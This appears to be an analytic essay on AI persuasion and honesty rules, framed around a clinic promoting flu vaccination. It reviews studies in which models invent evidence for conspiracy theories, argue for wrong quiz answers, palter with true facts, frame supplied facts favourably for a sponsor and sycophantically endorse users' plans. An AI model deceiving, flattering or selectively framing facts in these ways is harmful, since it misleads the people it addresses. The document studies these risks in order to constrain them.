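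Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they had learned. Opinions moved more in the conditions where people reported learning more, with a correlation of 0.87 in study 1 and 0.85 in study 2. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero.

They then compared each condition's effect on support with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in study 1, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in study 2. This evidence is limited. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which left little variation to correlate with their effect on support. In both samples, the approach that changed opinions most had no advantage in collecting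 signatures, but this doesn't show that opinions and actions are unrelated.

The most likely explanation is that the conversations affected supporters and non-supporters differently. In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. For example, someone who already supports electoral reform may sign a petition without further argument if they are asked and given a link.

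The same could happen at the clinic. Suppose that, of the 7,000 patients who would otherwise stay away, 3,000 want the vaccination but keep putting it off and 4,000 doubt that it works. Message A presents the evidence. It convinces 1,000 doubters, of whom 100 come in, and also brings in 200 of those who had been putting it off. Message B helps patients choose a day. It changes hardly any opinions but brings in 400 of those who already wanted to come. A would do better in a survey of attitudes, so an optimisation loop that used opinions as its proxy would discard B, even though B produces 100 more vaccinations.

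### Donations raised by AI and by canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with real money. In its fourth study, participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either a professional canvasser or the model Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The model had instructions to explain, with concrete facts, what a donation achieves. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

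| Partner | Extra donation per person, compared with a neutral chat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvasser | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

A thousand conversations would therefore raise about £213 extra with the AI and £66 with the canvassers. According to the paper's abstract, the AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as little as 2p or as much as 11p per person. The gap of 14.7p per person is more certain, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI. Since nobody could give more than £1, those extra donors account for at most 6p of the gap, and the rest came from larger gifts.

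The text format probably favoured the AI, because canvassers normally speak to people but here had to type every message during the conversation and could not paste in prepared answers. In the paper's experiments on opinions, the AI lost its lead over trained debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The canvassing result is evidence that an AI could replace a canvasser in a text chat, but much weaker evidence that it could replace one on a doorstep.

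Short posts had far smaller effects. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans six social media posts of up to 280 characters, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. People wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. In the first experiment, 658 participants gave on average 14.2% of the bonus to each AI post and 12.7% to each post by students and graduates trained in behavioural science. In the second, 642 participants gave on average 13.3% to each AI post and 10.5% to each post by lay writers, who were competing for $10 prizes.

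The AI's advantage was 0.15 cents per post in the first experiment and 0.28 cents in the second. All six posts competed for the same 10 cents, so money given to one charity was unavailable to the others. The experiments show that the AI's posts attracted a larger share, but not that charities would raise more in total if all of them used AI.

Caffier and colleagues also had the writers and the model tailor some posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailored posts raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment, but in the second they raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. In both experiments, posts tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than correctly tailored ones, so a sponsor with poor data could easily lose the gain from personalisation.

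### An adviser without a goal

A language model can also discuss a donation with someone without trying to increase it. It then acts as an adviser who helps the person decide, rather than a persuader who aims for a particular outcome, such as a signature or a larger gift. Both may give the same facts, but an adviser can succeed even if the person gives nothing.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize would go to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with no one. The model's instructions described the lottery and told it to stay on the subject, but did not give it a preferred answer.

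| Advice before the decision | Average donation |
|---|---|
| None | £30.40 |
| From another person | £28.30 |
| From the AI | £25.80 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment, with 572 people including the human advisers, was still large enough to detect a rise of about £20 in the average donation, which is what AI advice would have produced if it had raised donations by the same share of the money as the AI fundraiser did. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the effect of AI advice, compared with no advice, from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1, so a modest fall remains possible.

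Participants rated the AI adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it wrote about eight times as many words. But it usually endorsed the participant's plans, doing so in 87% of conversations by the researchers' coding, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested a donation to participants, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers conclude that it accommodated the views of the person it was talking to.

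Participants rated their adviser as less manipulative when they felt it agreed with them, whether it was a person or a machine. Asking recipients whether they were manipulated could therefore miss manipulation by a model that flatters them.

The instruction alone may not explain why one AI raised donations and the other did not. The charities and the models also differed, as did the money at stake, which was a certain £1 in one case and a small chance of £97 in the other. Maier and colleagues also had people in the advice groups state a preferred donation before the conversation, which may have made them less willing to change it. A cleaner comparison would give two groups the same model and the same decision, and vary only whether the model had a target.

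In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. These effects suggest that the sponsor's choice of what to promote matters a great deal, and that the harm from promoting a bad option can exceed the benefit from promoting a good one.

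The best-developed estimate for household finance comes from a simulation. For *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a representative sample of people wrote prompts asking for advice on spending and investing, and the researchers simulated what would happen to someone who followed GPT-5.2's answers for life. MIT Sloan reports that the sample had 1,000 adults and that the simulations ran from age 22 to 89. In the simulations, the advice led to larger savings buffers, wider use of diversified share funds and a gradual move out of shares with age, all broadly in line with economic theory. The advice was weaker after shocks such as unemployment, and it let portfolios drift.

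All of these gains depend on people doing what the model recommends, year after year. Maier and colleagues cite research in which many people say they follow chatbots' advice, but participants in their own study praised the adviser and gave about as much as people without one. The advice also depends on what people ask. In the simulations, men and women wrote different prompts, which accounted for two-thirds of the difference in the share allocations recommended to them. A household-spending adviser might do a lot of good, but these savings are simulated and may not match what families would actually save.

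### Electricity, showers and screen time

It is harder to change daily habits than to prompt a single donation. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* followed 233 university students in Beijing for four weeks before the messages began and five weeks after. Every student received a weekly report on their consumption. One group opened it as text through a link, and another received it as an image in the chat. The third group received the image plus suggestions a language model had written for each student, such as taking slightly shorter showers, with an estimate of how much each suggestion would save.

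| Weekly message | Electricity per room per day | Hot water per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Text report | 2.58 kWh | 34.7 litres |
| Image report | 2.53 kWh | 32.1 litres |
| Image report with AI suggestions | 2.03 kWh | 31.1 litres |

Rooms in the AI group used 0.56 kWh a day less than rooms in the text group (*p* = 0.014). Compared with the weeks before the messages, consumption fell by 32.4% in the AI group and 14.1% in the text group. Both groups received a report, so the difference measures what the image and the suggestions added. The image alone made almost no difference to electricity use, so the suggestions were probably responsible for most of the extra saving.

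The hot-water result is much less certain. The AI group used 3.6 litres a day less than the text group (*p* = 0.087), but the image group, which had no AI suggestions, also used 2.6 litres less than the text group. The remaining litre could easily be due to chance. The researchers point out that switching off an unused light takes little effort, while a shorter shower in a Beijing winter means giving up some comfort.

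Planning made up 19.2% of the content of the AI's messages, compared with 0.4% in the ordinary reports. This fits the petition results, where helping people plan was one of the better strategies, but the trial can't separate the effect of planning from that of longer and more varied messages. The advantage in electricity use appeared by the second week and lasted until the end of the trial, while students received new suggestions every week. In a survey three months later, students reported little return to their old habits.

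The trial's results warrant caution. The students reported their own daily meter and billing figures to the chatbot, and the electricity analysis covered only 169 of the 233 students because the others had too many missing or unusable entries. Running the model cost about $8 per student and saved about $2 in utilities, so the sponsor would have lost money at the prices of the time. Models have since become cheaper, so this problem may be temporary.

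Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, tried to reduce the time people spend on social media. They assigned 2,719 users in the UK and the US to one of four 14-minute conversations with GPT-5.2. Two used motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the interviewer helps people state their own reasons for changing. In "change talk", the AI steered people towards the drawbacks of social media, while in "decisional balance" it explored benefits and drawbacks equally. In the third conversation, direct persuasion, the AI cited research, argued back and pressed people to commit to a rule. In the fourth, the control, people talked about how they generally spent their time.

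| Conversation | Motivation straight afterwards | Motivation two weeks later | Predicted change in daily use | Reported change two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk | +0.52 SD | +0.15 SD | −25 min | −11 to −12 min |
| Decisional balance | +0.21 SD | +0.07 SD | −14.5 min | −11 to −12 min |
| Direct persuasion | +0.43 SD | +0.16 SD | −39 min | −24 min |

The figures are differences from the control group, and SD means standard deviations. Change talk increased motivation the most, but direct persuasion produced the largest reported reduction in use, about 24 minutes from a starting level of roughly three hours a day. The reductions after the other two conversations were only weakly significant. People in every group predicted a larger reduction than they later reported. Motivation or predictions alone would therefore have given a misleading estimate of the effect.

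Conversations using direct persuasion spent more time on concrete rules, and participants in them were the most likely to use technical aids such as app blockers. They were also more irritated and felt more pressure to change than the other groups. At the end of the first session, the researchers offered a premium app blocker and measured how much participants would actually pay for it. Only change talk clearly raised this amount, by $0.82 from $3.00, so even willingness to pay would not have predicted which conversation reduced use the most.

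Most participants already wanted to cut down on social media before they talked to the AI. They spent about 190 minutes a day on it and thought 104 would be ideal. Like the petition supporters who hadn't signed, they mainly needed help acting on a view they already held. Participants reported the reductions themselves, but for those who supplied phone screenshots, the two agreed well.

Chatbots may find it harder to increase vaccinations than petition signatures. The Beijing researchers cite a 2026 trial by Neil Sehgal and colleagues, who had chatbots talk to parents about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The conversations raised parents' intention to vaccinate, but the gain had disappeared after 45 days, and no group reported more vaccinations. This trial is the closest of these experiments to the clinic's problem, and its results give the clinic little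 reason to expect an increase nearly as large as the one in petition signatures.

### Paid attention, small stakes and reach

The petition, donation and social media experiments all paid people to have a conversation. Participants in the petition and donation studies earned about £12 an hour, or £2 for ten minutes, while the AI fundraiser brought in only an extra 21p per person. A charity that had to pay people at this rate to talk to its AI would lose money on every conversation. Nobody will pay the clinic's patients to chat about flu, and those who choose to may already have been planning to come in.

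The actions also required little effort or money. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that signing a petition takes little effort and that effects on vaccination or diet could differ. In the donation study, no one could lose more than £1, whereas AppcoUK's real donors had given Save the Children an average of about £36.50 each. Someone who gives 21p more after a pleasant conversation may still refuse to set up a monthly payment.

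The follow-ups show that effects fade. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers. In the same paper's opinion experiments, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. How much this matters depends on the behaviour. A petition signature or a flu vaccination stays done even if the person later loses enthusiasm. But someone who takes a daily medicine has to act every day, so a sponsor would need either a lasting effect or permission to keep sending messages.

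Simon argues that persuading people is easy and that the main limit is getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is real but modest, given how little the text costs to generate. The clinic would face the same limit. Suppose a conversation raised vaccination by 19.7 percentage points, the most generous assumption the petition results allow. If 500 of the 10,000 patients completed it, the clinic would gain about 100 vaccinations. A one-line text that all 10,000 read would achieve as much if it raised attendance by one percentage point.

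*Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay, replies to this argument. It also accepts that short exchanges with strangers rarely change important behaviour. But friends and partners probably influence people much more, because they spend so much time with them. Until now no sponsor could supply that much personal attention, whereas an AI can. If people spend hours a week with a chatbot they like, its influence could be large even if it is no more persuasive than a person.

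The reply is strongest where people start the conversation themselves, since the sponsor then doesn't have to win their attention. Hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week. This would help a company that runs a popular assistant, or a sponsor that pays such a company, but not a clinic that texts its patients. It is still unclear whether the influence adds up over many conversations. The Beijing students kept their electricity use down through five weeks of fresh suggestions, but they had volunteered for a trial with the same aim as the messages, which was to save energy.

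## Honesty: what it forbids and what it leaves open

In the clinic's problem, the message *m* must belong to *H*, the set of honest messages. If the clinic defines honesty more strictly, *H* contains fewer messages.

### Four strengths of the rule

A sponsor could adopt any of four rules, each of which includes the ones before it:

1. The truth rule bans false statements.
2. The evidence rule also bans statements that the sponsor has no good evidence for, even if they might turn out to be true.
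3. The fair-impression rule also bans true statements that mislead through what they select, emphasise or imply.
4. The candour rule also bans holding back facts that the recipient would want to know before deciding.

Suppose the model drafts this text: "Our flu vaccinations end on Friday. This year's vaccine is an excellent match for the flu going round. It halves your risk. Only 12 appointments left this week."

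In this invented case, the clinic will go on vaccinating until February and has 300 appointments next week. Nobody has yet measured how well the vaccine matches this winter's flu. Vaccination lowers a typical patient's chance of catching flu from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100, and 1 person in 10 feels achy or feverish for a day afterwards.

| Rule | What changes | The message afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The Friday deadline goes | "This year's vaccine is an excellent match for the flu going round. It halves your risk. Only 12 appointments left this week." |
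| Evidence | The claim about the match goes | "Flu vaccination halves your risk. Only 12 appointments left this week." |
| Fair impression | The risks become absolute, and next week's appointments appear | "Flu vaccination lowers your chance of catching flu from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100. We have 12 appointments this week and 300 next week." |
| Candour | The side effect appears | The same, plus "1 person in 10 feels achy or feverish for a day afterwards." |

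The sentence about 12 appointments satisfies the truth and evidence rules because the clinic can prove it. But a patient who hurries to book because she thinks appointments are running out believes something false, and if the clinic intended this, it deceived her.

The stricter rules are harder to apply. The clinic needs only the sentence and the facts to check the truth rule, but it also has to know what patients will conclude to check the fair-impression rule. The candour rule has no obvious limit, since a patient may also want to know that the pharmacy across the road has no queue. One possible limit is to require only material facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), a test of how language models present evidence, counts a fact as material if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. Who paid for the message and whether a machine wrote it may be material too,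 though a sponsor can cover these with a separate disclosure rule.

The message telling the widow not to let her husband down satisfies the truth and evidence rules. It breaks the fair-impression rule only if "Don't let him down" counts as implying that she would wrong him by staying at home.

### What a ban on false claims costs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how an instruction to be truthful affects persuasion. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a language model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

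The first three studies used GPT-4o. In studies 1 and 2, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence in its prompt instructions, and for study 1 they had also removed the model's safeguards through further training. In study 3, they instructed the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Study | Belief after the model argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims, for / against |
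|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No safeguards, free to invent | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| 2. Standard model, free to invent | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| 3. Standard model, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

When the model could invent evidence, it promoted the theories about as well as it debunked them. The truth instruction removed over 60% of the standard model's effect when it argued for a theory, but only 2 points when it argued against one, a drop that could easily be chance. Honesty therefore made the model little less persuasive when its conclusion was true. The clinic is in this position as long as the vaccine does what the clinic's messages claim.

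Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the truthful model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. These figures imply that it rose by about 8 points in the others, so weaker arguments and failures to follow the instruction each account for a substantial part of the drop.

Costello and colleagues recruited the third sample separately, and its average age was 48, compared with 59 in the first two. The comparison between studies is therefore not randomised. But the samples responded similarly when the model argued against the theories, so differences between them probably don't explain the result.

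The truthful model still raised belief by 4.6 points, apparently by paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in study 3, belief in the theories rose by 5.1 points. A rule requiring only that statements be true would not stop this, so honesty rules would also have to require that the overall impression be fair.

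Study 4 used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points (41% of its claims were false), Grok 4 by 20.9 points (82% false) and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points (89% false). The model with the lowest share of false claims had the largest effect, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

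The participants in study 4 also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. After the models argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After they argued for a theory, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, and no model's increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. If so, a sponsor that lies to get people to act publicly may gain less than the belief ratings suggest, though no one in the study actually published anything.

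### Whether recipients notice

The evidence is weak that recipients can enforce honesty themselves by recognising and ignoring false arguments. In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants rated the arguments of the model that promoted conspiracy theories as stronger than those of the model that debunked them, 4.11 against 3.84 out of 5. Trust in AI also rose more among participants who talked to the promoting model. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level, but a sponsor that deceives people is unlikely to arrange one.

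*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared truthful and deceptive persuasion on questions with checkable answers. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the correct answer or an incorrect one, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

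| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%. These rates greatly overstate how much more persuasive truthful arguments were, because quiz takers often already knew the right answer. Compared with people working alone, Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1 points.

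Deceptive arguments also had more answers to change, because people answering alone got about 70 of every 100 questions right and 30 wrong. If each kind of argument moved answers only in its intended direction, truthful arguments corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and deceptive ones turned about 22% of the correct answers wrong. Truthful arguments had the higher success rate, but not by enough to protect people. In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 17.5.

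Quiz takers became warier of Claude when it argued for wrong answers, following its advice about 1.6 percentage points less often with each further question. There was no clear decline when it argued for right answers, and human persuaders did not lose influence in either case. All the quiz takers were warned at the start that the advice might be unhelpful, but few patients get such a warning with a text from their clinic.

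Claude's advantage over people may have come partly from sounding certain. It used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and quiz takers complied more when persuaders used them. The analysis was exploratory, and these words may just accompany something else that persuades. If certainty does persuade, the evidence rule would make the model less persuasive when the evidence is mixed, because it would have to sound less sure.

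*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people learn to distrust a bad adviser much better when they find out the right answers. In conversations about science, probability and logic, some participants had an AI adviser that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. When the experimenters revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that a good record gave the adviser no advantage.

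The clinic's patients resemble the group without feedback. Someone who gets vaccinated and stays well can't tell whether the vaccine protected her or she would have avoided flu anyway. She has little chance of discovering that the clinic exaggerated, so the rule has to limit what the sender can say.

### How accuracy falls as persuasion rises

A model can also include false claims in its messages without being told to lie. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the British experiments behind Simon's account of the advantage of conversation over fixed messages. The three studies had 76,977 participants, and the researchers used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of the models' claims. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but some of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less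 accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |

The second row gives results for openly available models, which were used in something close to an optimisation loop. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose among them by predicted change in opinion. Any effect on accuracy was therefore a side effect.

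Prompts had a similar effect. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. But with the evidence prompt, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, down from 78% with other prompts. A model told to argue from evidence therefore still needs a rule that the evidence be real.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The AI would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

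The false claims may have contributed little to the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test of lying because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions is more informative. It found that the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

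Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, deleting all seven inaccurate claims from the most persuasive conversations would reduce their 15.9-point effect by about 2 points, even if the model did not replace them. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 comes from comparing whole strategies, not from adding or removing single claims. But like the conspiracy experiments, it suggests that a sponsor with enough true claims loses little persuasive effect by giving up false ones.

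### True facts arranged for a purpose

Models that keep almost entirely to the facts can still favour their sponsor. Giannouris and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios in which someone had to make a decision, such as whether to join a health insurance plan, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve models summarised the facts twice, first neutrally and then as an employee of an organisation that wanted a particular result, such as more enrolments. The prompt contained no instruction to mislead anyone.

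The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts in their neutral summaries and 98.5% in the summaries with a goal. But all 12 models described the facts more favourably when they had a goal. All 12 also put favourable facts earlier, and the shift was statistically significant for 11 of them. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often.

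In one neutral summary of an insurance plan, a model wrote that the most a family could have to pay in a year was $8,900. When given the goal of raising enrolment, the same model wrote "just $8,900". It also described the lack of cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net" and added that this restriction kept premiums low, which the supplied facts didn't support. The evidence rule would remove the claim about premiums and leave the rest. The neutral prompt told models to use only the supplied facts and the other prompt didn't. This difference may explain the added claim, but it is less likely to explain the changes in order and tone.

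Two people then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair had a goal. They could see all six facts, and they judged whether either summary gave a better impression than the evidence justified. They picked out the summary with a goal as too favourable in 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs with the largest measured distortion, compared with 14% on the 25 pairs with the smallest.

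A clinic could therefore test its messages against the fair-impression rule by showing them, with the full list of facts, to a few outsiders. The test won't settle every case, because even for the most distorted pairs, 44% of the judgments did not pick the summary with a goal as the misleading one. A clinic that only checked whether each material fact appeared somewhere in the text would pass nearly all of these summaries.

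### Honest recommendations to a rational buyer

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that a sponsor can sometimes steer even a recipient who reasons perfectly, knows what the sponsor wants and hears nothing false. Its main example has a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers work for a seller and a buyer.

A seller has 100 products, 30 of which would suit the buyer. The buyer knows there are 30 but not which ones, and she buys a product only if it has at least a 50% chance of suiting her. Without more information she buys nothing, since each product has a 30% chance. If the seller told her which ones were suitable, she would buy those 30.

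Instead, he announces that he will recommend every suitable product and 3/7 of the unsuitable ones. He therefore recommends 30 suitable products and 30 unsuitable ones:

> P(suitable | recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The buyer buys all 60 recommended products, twice as many as she would with full information, even though she knows the seller's policy and why he chose it. Because exactly 50% of them are suitable, she could just as well refuse, and in the model she buys by assumption. The seller could give her a definite reason to buy by recommending 29 unsuitable products instead of 30.

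No other policy would sell more. The buyer's beliefs must average 30% across all the products, so anything that raises her belief about some must lower it about others. She buys a product only when her belief is at least 50%, so she can buy at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the products.

The recommendations do not help the buyer. Suppose a choice is right when she buys a suitable product or turns down an unsuitable one, and all mistakes are equally bad. Buying nothing gives her 70 right choices. Following the recommendations also gives her 70, from 30 purchases and 40 refusals. With full information she would make 100.

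The seller's policy satisfies the truth, evidence and fair-impression rules, because the buyer knows that each recommended product has no better than an even chance of being suitable. But if the seller knows which products are suitable, the candour rule forbids the policy, because that is what the buyer wants to know.

But the seller can choose not to find out exactly which products are suitable. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor starts with the same beliefs as the judge, chooses which investigation to carry out, and must report the full result. The seller could likewise commission a crude test that passes every suitable product and 3/7 of the others. He could publish every result and still sell the same 60 products. Similarly, a clinic could ask vaccinated patients whether the staff were friendly but never ask about side effects. To prevent this, an honesty rule would have to cover what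 the sponsor chooses to find out as well as what it says.

### What commitment does

These results depend on commitment: the seller can't depart from the policy he announced. If he could, he would recommend every unsuitable product too, to sell more. The buyer would expect this, ignore his recommendations and buy nothing. The seller therefore makes 60 more sales by committing to a partly informative policy.

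*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines commitment that sometimes fails. In its example, a political leader can sometimes replace a central bank's official report with a message of her choice. Suppose the seller ignores his policy 20% of the time and recommends the product whether or not it is suitable, and the buyer knows how often this happens. The seller can still sell 60 if his official policy is stricter and recommends only 2/7 of the unsuitable products. A stricter policy can compensate as long as he ignores it no more than 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. Above that, even the strictest policy can't make his recommendations worth following, and he sells nothing.

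A sponsor could come close to committing to a policy by publishing its model's instructions and letting outsiders confirm that the sponsor uses them. But most recipients know nothing about the policy behind a message. If the buyer took "recommended" to mean "suitable", the seller could recommend all 100 products and sell every one. The limit of 60 therefore protects only a buyer who knows the policy and reasons correctly about it.

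In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used this theory to train models. One model argued for a claim and another responded with its own position. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train the first model to persuade the second. Even a small model became significantly more persuasive.

Cheng and You describe this as influence through selective disclosure, without deception. But the reward depended only on the position the second model ended up taking, not on whether the arguments were true. The recipients were also simulated. A group of 45 people found their reactions broadly reasonable, but the study didn't test whether the trained model could persuade people.

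### Changing what the buyer believes beforehand

The buyer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model starts with accurate beliefs. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which the sponsor can change those beliefs through framing, before giving her any information about a particular product. A framing is wording that stays the same whatever the facts about that product, such as a clothing brand's slogan for a whole range. It shifts the buyer's prior, the belief she holds before she hears about the product. A signal about the product, such as a discount or a recommendation, then updates that belief in the usual way.

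A tiny shift in a buyer's starting belief can have a large effect on what she buys. The paper's courtroom example can be restated with a seller who has a fixed policy of recommending every suitable product and half of the others, when 33% of products are suitable. The paper's description swaps the guilty and the innocent, but its figures fit this version. A buyer who starts out believing that 33% of products suit her thinks a recommended product has a 49.6% chance of suiting her, so she buys nothing. If a slogan raises her starting belief to one in three, that chance reaches 50% and she buys everything the seller recommends, which is about 66% of his products.

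A seller who can adjust the policy as well gains even more. In the original example, 30 products in 100 are suitable. Suppose a slogan makes the buyer think that the number is 40 or 50, and the seller chooses the best policy for each belief:

| Products the buyer thinks are suitable | Unsuitable products he recommends | Products sold | Share of purchases that suit her | Her right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
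| 30 (correct) | 30 of 70 | 60 | 50% | 70 |
| 40 | 47 of 70 | 77 | 39% | 53 |
| 50 | 70 of 70 | 100 | 30% | 30 |

A slogan such as "Made for people like you" contains nothing a fact-checker could mark as false. Yet once it has made the buyer too hopeful, she buys products she would refuse if she knew the real odds, and she would have been better off without the seller's advice. When her starting belief is accurate, she does no worse than if the seller had said nothing.

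Dütting and colleagues also studied how hard it is to find the best framing. If the policy is fixed, a small error in predicting how people will read a slogan can wipe out the gain, as the gap between 33% and one in three shows. If the sponsor can change the policy along with the slogan, small errors reduce the gain only slightly, because the sponsor can choose a slightly more cautious policy. They had language models propose slogans, estimate what customers would believe after reading them, and revise the wording. They call their tests of these estimates preliminary.

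The clinic can check for this kind of steering by measuring beliefs as well as attendance. After sending a message to a small group, it could ask them how likely they think they are to catch flu with and without the vaccination. In the invented case, the true figures were 2 in 100 with it and 4 in 100 without. If a message raises attendance because patients now think their unvaccinated risk is 40 in 100, it breaks the fair-impression rule, even if the clinic can prove every sentence in it.

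## Non-coercion: threats, pressure and the freedom to refuse

The clinic's second constraint requires each offer to belong to *F*, the set of offers that leave the patient free to refuse. Honesty doesn't guarantee this. The threat "If you are not vaccinated by 30 November, we will stop renewing your prescriptions" may be true, and a patient who believes it has more reason to give in.

### Threats, offers and baselines

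A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses. An offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. To tell them apart, let *b* be how well off she is at some starting point, called the baseline, and let *r* be how well off she will be if she refuses:

> threat: *r* < *b*
>
> offer: *r* = *b*, and she ends up above *b* if she accepts

Most philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay relies on a baseline of this kind, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. Nozick held, roughly, that one person coerces another when he credibly threatens a bad consequence for an action and she gives up the action partly to avoid that consequence. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains that, on this account, she is coerced only if she gives in. The clinic's rule has to apply before anyone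 gives in, so it must ban the threat itself.

Nozick's baseline is the normal and expected course of events, but he saw a difficulty with it. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the victim would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises another objection, from Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

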